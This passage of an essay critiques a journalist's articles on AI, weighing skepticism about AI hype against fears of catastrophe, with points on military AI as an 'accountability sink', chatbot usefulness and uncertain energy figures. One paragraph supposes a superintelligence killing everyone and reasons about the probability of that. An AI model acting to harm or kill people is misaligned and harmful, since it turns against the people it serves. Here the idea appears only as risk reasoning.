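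AI can also be dangerous because it works badly, so a skeptic can fear an AI catastrophe without believing that the machine is intelligent. Doctorow says the most dangerous military use of AI so far has been as an "accountability sink", which lets people blame a machine for their own decision to kill. He also worries about error-prone systems that choose targets too quickly for anyone to review. He compares this to a 1980s fear that a flock of seagulls would be mistaken for missiles and set off an automatic nuclear launch.

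Extinction caused by a superintelligence is different, because it can happen only if somebody builds one. Its probability is the chance that somebody does, multiplied by the chance that the superintelligence then kills everyone. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of superintelligence within 20 years can't consistently put the risk of this kind of extinction in that period above 5%. If they also think a superintelligence would be as likely as not to kill everyone, they should put the risk at 2.5%. They could reasonably find that intolerable, so a person can doubt that superintelligence is close and still fear it a good deal.

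Someone who insists that AI will never be more than a collection of plugins can't consistently accuse the companies of risking human extinction by building a superintelligence. Company leaders are just as inconsistent when they tell investors that their systems will soon outthink everyone and then tell legislators that the danger is science fiction.

Rozsa avoids this conflict because he doesn't discuss extinction in either article. But he expresses some skepticism about the industry's promises in the DeepSeek article. He writes that people often dismiss the money and electricity AI requires as a trade-off for the bright future it will allegedly bring, and that a Google search or another person can often do what AI business leaders want to hand over to AI. David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, told him it was unclear whether most uses of systems like ChatGPT and DeepSeek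 provide benefits. This criticism goes well beyond Rozsa's remark about unreliable deepfake detectors, but it takes up only a few sentences, and Rolnick provides much of the argument.

Rozsa was also less skeptical of a promise he liked, that AI could be developed without a catastrophic carbon footprint. He wrote that policymakers and investors should acknowledge this, even though Rolnick had warned him that there was almost no information about the energy use of ChatGPT or DeepSeek, that any figures were therefore speculation, and that a massive difference between the two was unlikely. DeepSeek's efficiency may have justified some hope, but after Rolnick's answer Rozsa had little reason to present the claim as established.

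The two articles are consistent, because software can be very good at faking faces while chatbots are of little use for most of the tasks people give them. But the deepfake warning depends on the software working well, so Rozsa couldn't have dismissed deepfakes as hype without giving up the warning.
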